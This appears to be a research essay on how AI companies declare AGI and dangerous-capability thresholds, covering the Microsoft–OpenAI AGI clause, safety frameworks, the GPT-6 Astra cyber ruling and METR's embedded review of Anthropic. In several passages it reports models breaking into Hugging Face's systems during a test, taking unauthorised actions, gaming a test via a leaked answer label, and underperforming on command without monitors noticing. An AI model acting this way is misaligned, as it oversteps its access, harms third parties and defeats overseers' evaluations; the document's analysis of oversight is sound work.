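That order suited the parties' interests. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so it was unlikely to stay silent about a system that qualified, and the panel protected Microsoft from a false declaration. The same procedure would work badly for a dangerous capability, because a declaration would bring restrictions and the developer would have a reason never to make one.

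The panel's ruling mattered much less under the new agreement, because Microsoft kept its most valuable rights whatever the panel decided. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports from the trial that Microsoft got nothing after AGI under the early agreements.

| Term of the October 2025 agreement | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products, including any built after AGI | After 2032, whatever the panel ruled |
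| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | On verification or after 2030, whichever came first |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | On verification, with no fixed date announced |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for outside software developers | At "AGI" |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | When AGI was "declared" |

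Because the research rights had a fixed end date, the parties had less reason to fight over them as time passed. Verification at the start of 2027 would have ended the rights four years early, but verification at the start of 2030 would have ended them only one year early. The revenue payments had no fixed end date, so OpenAI would have kept a strong interest in having AGI verified.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 27% after the restructuring, slightly reduced the conflict. For every dollar OpenAI no longer owed it, Microsoft would lose that dollar, but its shares would gain about 27 cents in value, ignoring tax.

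The last two rows of the table show a problem with the published wording. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had disagreed, the declaration might have ended the limits on Microsoft's computing power, while the revenue payments continued because nobody had verified AGI. The full contract may have dealt with this case, but the summary did not explain whether "declared", "verifies" and plain "AGI" referred to the same moment.

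TechRadar noticed that the summary mentioned the panel in only one sentence. Edwards (2025) pointed out in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that the companies hadn't disclosed who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. The companies also announced no method of appointment, deadline, right to test OpenAI's models or route of appeal. Outsiders couldn't assess whether the panel was independent without knowing who would choose and pay the experts. By contrast, the committees that rule on credit defaults publish their rules, members and votes.

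The companies mentioned the process again on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI has achieved it remain the same. The companies didn't reveal whether that definition was the charter's wording, the profit test or something newer.

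### Payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress"

Two months later they replaced the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) set out the new terms on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence, now non-exclusive, to models and products through 2032, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

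The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. AGI no longer affects the payments, since they continue whatever OpenAI builds, but the announcement doesn't establish that the panel has gone too. Willison cautiously inferred that it has, while *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reported it as fact. The April terms don't cover the rights to research methods, which the panel could have ended early. But Siegler relays a September remark by Greg Brockman that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which makes it very likely that the whole clause has ended.

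The nonprofit's board doesn't seem to have resumed its role of determining when OpenAI has reached AGI. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the board's powers and no longer includes this one.

Whether OpenAI gained from the change depends on when the panel would have verified AGI. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $4 billion a year and the cap never applied. If the panel would have verified AGI at the end of 2027, the new terms would cost OpenAI an extra $12 billion, for 2028 to 2030. If the panel would have waited until the end of 2035, the new terms would save OpenAI $20 billion. If OpenAI had been sure that the panel would verify AGI soon, it should have wanted something in return for giving up the trigger, and it did get the cap and the freedom to use other clouds. The deal is therefore weak evidence of when either company expected AGI.

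Talking about AGI carried less contractual risk after the October terms changed. Under those terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether Brockman's September remarks to Fried and other reporters were an AGI declaration on OpenAI's behalf.

### Why the companies dropped the trigger

The vagueness of the definition can't explain why OpenAI and Microsoft dropped it in April, because it was just as vague in February, when they publicly reaffirmed it. The profit test, if it still applied, was also fairly concrete. The companies do seem to have found the definition hard to work with, since they turned first to a board, then to a profit test and then to a panel. Willison argues that a contract that depends on AGI needs something more concrete than the charter's wording, and Siegler mocks the companies for relying on a term that even they couldn't agree on.

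Bargaining over other terms explains the timing better. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes Microsoft as hinting that it might dispute OpenAI's cloud deal with Amazon, though it took no legal action. To work freely with Amazon, OpenAI needed to end Microsoft's exclusive rights, which were due to last until AGI. Reopening exclusivity and revenue sharing meant rewriting most of the terms that depended on AGI. The October agreement arose similarly, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. No published document shows what either side gave up specifically to remove the clause.

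OpenAI's announcement said the change would provide "long-term clarity" and greater predictability, and there was a good reason to want both. Field notes that OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Buyers would have had to value a company whose largest partner might lose its income from OpenAI after a ruling by unnamed experts applying an unpublished definition. Payments that end in 2030 would be much easier to value. It is plausible that investors asked for the change, but nobody has documented it.

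Most likely, the companies renegotiated because of the Amazon deal and chose to use dates because they wanted predictable payments. The vague definition of AGI mattered because it made the old payments hard to predict.

### What a date can replace

The panel existed on paper for six months. It is not known to have made a ruling or to have had any members. Its disappearance therefore isn't evidence that experts can't judge AGI, and nobody learned whether Microsoft would have accepted a finding that AGI had been reached if it ended its income from OpenAI.

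The contract's history is better evidence of what the parties were willing to risk. When Microsoft had invested $1 billion and AGI seemed remote, it agreed to let OpenAI's own board decide whether AGI had been reached. As the sums grew, the companies reportedly added a financial criterion. They then brought outsiders into the decision and protected Microsoft's main rights from its effects, and finally removed the decision from the contract. This is one contract between two companies that were also renegotiating much else, so others might choose differently.

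OpenAI and Microsoft could manage without a ruling on whether AGI had been reached because they were mainly dividing money and access, which can be done using fixed dates. Fixed dates can't replace a ruling in a safety rule. Safeguards required from 2031 would arrive too late for a dangerous model built in 2028 and would be a needless burden if nobody built one until 2040.

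## How AI companies have declared their own dangerous-capability thresholds

So far, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when their own models have become dangerous. They do so under safety frameworks, published documents in which a developer sets capability thresholds and promises safeguards for any model that reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these promises are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require frameworks by law.

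### Who makes the ruling

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Staff experts | Staff, with an internal Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with outside experts "as needed" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who else has a say | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in some cases | A board committee that can delay a launch | Not specified |

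Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of Anthropic's safety framework, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, only after deciding. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rival models already pose, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

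Anthropic must get an outside review only if it finds that a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and it also cuts important information from the public report. If it finds that no model has crossed the threshold, no review is required, though the Trust can still ask for one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. An advisory group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder. OpenAI publishes its decisions in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

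Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold low enough to give warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level", then more closely assesses any model that triggers the alert. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks, but the company concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to raise the alert threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level. This avoids repeated false alarms, but it also lets the company make its own warning system less sensitive.

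At all three companies, the people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed work for the business that would bear the cost of any delay, and none of the frameworks gives outsiders a vote.

### Declaring because nobody can rule it out

| Date | Model | Ruling | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out the weapons threshold | ASL-3 protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High for biology | Extra safeguards at release |
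| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High for cybersecurity | Extra safeguards at release |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the AI research threshold | A sabotage risk report anyway |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical for cybersecurity | Tighter security, some work paused |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical for cybersecurity | Restricted access to its strongest cyber abilities |

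Anthropic had promised to apply protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. These protections included classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and tighter security against theft. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections without having determined that the model could provide such help. It had ruled out this capability for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. In one test of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

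OpenAI took the same approach to biology two months later, and to cybersecurity the following February. In effect, both companies declare a crossing even when its probability is low. Suppose ten models each have a 30% chance of having crossed a threshold. A company that declares whenever it can't rule out a crossing declares all ten, and on average makes seven false declarations and misses no crossings. A company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not declares none, and on average misses three. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false declaration, the first company's errors do 7 units of harm and the second's do 27.

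Precaution is therefore sensible when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the danger, but it makes the ruling less informative. "Treated as High" could mean that the company thinks a crossing is 5% likely or 80% likely, and neither company has set a probability below which it would consider a crossing ruled out. Saturated tests make this worse, because passing one is no longer evidence of danger and the company can't use the test to rule danger out either. It may end up declaring a crossing for every later model, whatever that model can do.

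Precautionary declarations also become harder to make as the response they require becomes more demanding. In February 2026 Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Nine months earlier, similar doubt about weapons had been enough for Anthropic to make a precautionary declaration. This time it made no such declaration, but it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was much of what a crossing would have required.

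Anthropic's confidence kept falling. In August it again found that its models were below the threshold but said its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Webull, an investment platform. By then Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its products. METR had already judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its own conclusion.

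### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

Astra is the clearest case of a precautionary declaration that led to a firm one. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios that "OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

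On 18 August OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the threshold. That day Fortune (2026) reported that the company had determined Astra *was* a Critical risk. OpenAI was already applying the safeguards for a Critical model, so a careful reader could have concluded either that Astra might meet the threshold or that it did.

OpenAI made its firm ruling on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and gained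 full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but whether the model meets the criterion as written is less clear. The criterion requires a model to find and exploit flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" or to carry out novel attacks from only a high-level goal. OpenAI described success against a browser and an operating system but didn't specify how many systems count as "many". Because the ruling delayed a launch, OpenAI had little reason to stretch the wording to declare the threshold crossed, although a reputation for building the most powerful hacking model could attract customers. The ruling is still better evidence than Greg Brockman's remark about AGI two days later, which required no sacrifice from the company.

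In the same announcement, OpenAI also ruled that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Unlike the first ruling, this one served OpenAI's interests. The standard was also vaguer, since it required the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor. Whether 91.5% is sufficient depends on how many people would try to trick it and what the other layers of protection would catch.

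OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats Astra as High for biology "precautionarily", more than a year after the first such ruling. It gives four test results:

| Test | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology laboratory problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
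| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra passes the third test only with this adjustment. The adjustment is probably right, since Astra refused about 27% of the questions and answered about 86% of the others correctly. But OpenAI thinks the third and fourth tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them, which would leave one pass and one fail.

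Astra scored below the cutoff on all four tests for the Critical level in biology. Three of those tests are new, and OpenAI chose their cutoffs partly by surveying 14 outside experts. OpenAI is retiring an older test partly because some earlier versions of the model found a label in the test software containing "single_true", which revealed how many answers were correct.

OpenAI also ruled that Astra is below the High level for self-improvement. A ruling that a model falls below a threshold is reliable only if the model performed as well as it could on the tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra did this without being instructed to.

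### Two models, one simulated attack

In April 2026, two companies' frameworks treated similar models differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI classed its cyber capability as High. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs, or 3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic had said in an earlier version of its policy that the right threshold was not yet clear, and it dropped the cyber category from the February 2026 version.

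Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. A company can evidently respond to a danger that its framework doesn't mention. But the framework didn't require the restriction, and outsiders had no criterion for judging when Anthropic should impose or lift it.

Ten runs is also a small sample. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least as large as 2 against 6 would still appear about one time in six. OpenAI's ruling didn't depend on this test alone, since OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February even though that model completed the attack in none of its 10 runs.

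The paper proposes a shared minimum standard that would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole attack, even if it rarely succeeds. Testers would fix the number of runs in advance and give every model the same computing budget of 100 million tokens, because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. A model would cross the threshold only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate was above zero, so that a single lucky run could not decide the result.

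That requirement doesn't work, because the paper's method puts the lower end above zero after a single success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would cross the threshold in 40% of ten-run tests. A better rule might require the lower end to exceed 5%. On ten runs, Mythos Preview would pass with a lower end of about 26%, while GPT-5.5 would fall short at about 3% and need more runs.

### Expected harm as a common unit

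The companies' thresholds also measure different things. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's asks whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". The same model can cross one and not the other. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would translate both into a common unit:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

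The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it, added up across types of attack. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts of one type a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $600 million, so the model adds $400 million. Restricting the model to trusted customers might cut the added harm to a tenth, or $40 million.

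The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of harm a year. It compares the harm AI would add with $1 billion, a figure from California law. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, it calculates that restrictions would have to cut the added harm to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. That implies public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. The plausible range for existing cybercrime is $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the added harm between $13 billion and $135 billion, still far above $1 billion.

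Other assumptions could move it much further. The paper relies on its own estimates of how many more attacks AI would cause and how well restrictions work, and describes them as illustrative. It also compares a yearly total with a legal figure for a single incident. The calculation is more useful for showing what an auditor should measure, such as how often people get past identity checks, than for setting a cutoff now.

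This approach also has a design problem, because whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the safeguards its developer has chosen. The finding is therefore no longer separate from the response, and a developer could avoid a declaration by overestimating how well its safeguards work.

For automated AI research, the paper bases its threshold on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. An assessor measures AI progress, works out the normal trend and checks whether a new model breaks it. Similarly, Anthropic's threshold can be crossed if the rate of progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold each year, doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year.

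Such a test can miss AI's contribution when something else is slowing progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate, but AI systems doing research doubled it again. The trend would look normal, so nobody would declare that the threshold had been crossed. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this case would not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend might stay steady. That reading is defensible, but if the shortage ended suddenly, the rate could double with little warning.

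The paper gives no number for biology because there was too little evidence. Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to estimate attempts and losses, but biological attacks are rare. For biological risks, precautionary declarations may remain the best option for some time.

### Thresholds that moved as models approached

A company can also avoid a declaration by changing the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently, so that reaching it would prompt more tests instead of automatically requiring ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first described, didn't justify those safeguards.

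In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It said persuasion didn't fit its criteria and it would rely on measures such as restricting political campaigning in its terms of service, Fortune (2025) reports. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion might also need a societal response, but that this didn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI's April update also allowed it to consider releasing a model rated Critical if a rival had already released a similar one.

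Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026, two weeks after admitting how hard it had become to rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits Anthropic to delaying development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

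Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both responses are reasonable, because a promise that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep was never much protection, though people who trusted it had no way of knowing that beforehand.

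Anthropic then reworded the AI research threshold in April and again in July. It described the April change as clarifying that the doubling refers to progress in AI, not to researchers' productivity. In August, with Astra near the Critical level, OpenAI said it was also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The timing doesn't prove bad faith. People often discover that a definition is faulty only when they have to apply it, and Anthropic says this one has "proven difficult to operationalize". But outsiders can't tell an honest correction from a convenient one when the same company writes the threshold and applies it. Companies could help outsiders judge by publishing whether each current model crosses the threshold under both the old wording and the new. If the results matched, the change would arouse much less suspicion.

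### The training pauses

OpenAI also slowed its training in the summer of 2026, mainly because of an incident that no threshold had caught. In July, several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. OpenAI had not classed any model as Critical at the time. Its thresholds measure what models can do, but the incident also depended on how they behaved. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, attributed the behaviour to the models trying to get a high score rather than to a longer-term scheme.

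OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, using the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, so the main pauses had ended before Astra's release in September.

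Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities got ahead of safety work. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. But at the start of September it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test.

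Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomes the training pauses but asks for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Outsiders learned of both pauses from the companies and could not check when work had stopped or whether the conditions for restarting were strict enough.

OpenAI did adopt one rule that is more predictable. When its monitors report that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

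## Outside assessors inside an AI laboratory

An outsider checking a company's ruling on its own models needs to see much of what the company's staff see. In August 2026 Anthropic gave the nonprofit evaluator METR nearly this much access. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. Both questions bear on whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, a possibility the company was finding harder and harder to rule out.

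### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training results, computing power, headcount and the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping.

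Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic for the models' scores.

The records included the date when each model became available to most employees, including some models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

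### How much faster

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed. The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
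|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger.

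METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

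But researchers also use computing power to run experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) borrows a simple model of how the two inputs combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. Assuming it did so, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Figures on how much Anthropic actually expanded its experiments could overturn this argument, because Tadepalli infers the expansion from the incentive.

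In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and had found in earlier research that it was hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that the figure is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each step is rough, and different assumptions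 could change the answer a lot.

"Twice as fast" may also not apply to the less well-specified parts of research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports new tests of public models. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which experiment to run next is probably more like these tasks than like a benchmark that software can mark.

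### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. The assessment explains that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

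These terms let Anthropic hide the reasons for the verdict much more easily than the verdict itself. Readers can examine METR's analysis of the index and dispute its assumptions. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But nobody outside can check Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models or METR's main reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI.

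Readers can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. That finding may matter more than the estimate of current speed. METR had the data but couldn't show it, unlike famine analysts, who have had to rule without data. METR accepted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read the same records differently.

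Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. His agreement carries some weight because he is one of the two people who decide whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds, though he has an interest in how the public sees the evidence.

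*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a narrower right to redact, under which a company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting would probably satisfy that rule, so readers would be no better off. It might help more to let a second evaluator or a government body read the full version and report whether the public one is a fair summary. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

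### The August ruling, seen from inside

METR's access revealed a doubt that outsiders couldn't have known about. In August, when Anthropic ruled that it was still below its threshold, it told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version that METR read, Anthropic was more hesitant and gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

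METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review also judges it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The estimates are too close to the threshold of two to establish which side Anthropic was on. If the 95% interval for the October index is treated as a rough probability distribution, there was about a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. On that evidence, a body that considered a false declaration and a missed crossing equally bad would not have declared a crossing, but one that considered a missed crossing nine times as bad would have.

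The wording of the criterion leaves more room for argument. By Cotra's account, the doubling is measured against the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much. If METR's comparison period was unusually slow, a fairer baseline would lower its figure. But Anthropic can also count a doubling it expects but hasn't yet observed. In the same week as METR's report, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had.

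METR published its review 113 days after the date of the models it judged. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it made progress in that time that would previously have taken more than seven months.

### Regular measurements and more evaluators

A one-off assessment soon goes out of date at that speed. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed three measurements that developers could repeat and published its own current figures. The measurements cover how much of AI research and development is done by AI, how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents on the company's systems, and how the company divides up its computing power.

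Wheatley (2026) explains why Anthropic chose its measurements in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The first is meant to show whether AI is moving from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for example by choosing the direction of research. Anthropic included computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs, which would make it useful in an agreement to slow AI development.

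None of the three directly measures whether progress has doubled, which is Anthropic's threshold. AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code while researchers waited just as long for their experiments to finish, so a rise in the share of work done by AI is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed. A long record of how much computing power experiments use would help settle the disagreement between Tadepalli and METR.

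Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like these. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Several evaluators could disagree in public, which would show readers how much depends on interpretation. Having several would add less if Anthropic gave them all the same selection of records.

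Outside assessors have only very recently begun working inside AI laboratories. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first arrangement of this kind was a pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents that were often unreliable.

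### How independent is METR?

METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier ones. But it accepts large numbers of free tokens, which it uses to run the companies' models. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to use its report on a company to disclose any that remain.

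*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published before the November assessment, argues that it is not. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that such ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit, and that METR has too few people and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it.

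METR's record offers some evidence of its impartiality. In its critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a no. In November it took a less favourable view of the threshold than Anthropic had. It also doesn't seem to have set out to find an acceleration, since Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

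An evaluator that hopes to return next quarter has a reason to stay on good terms with the laboratory, regardless of who pays its staff. The November finding wasn't clearly against Anthropic's interests, because its chief executive was already calling for a slowdown and some investors like companies that are speeding up. A finding that prevented a launch would be a harder test of the evaluator's independence.

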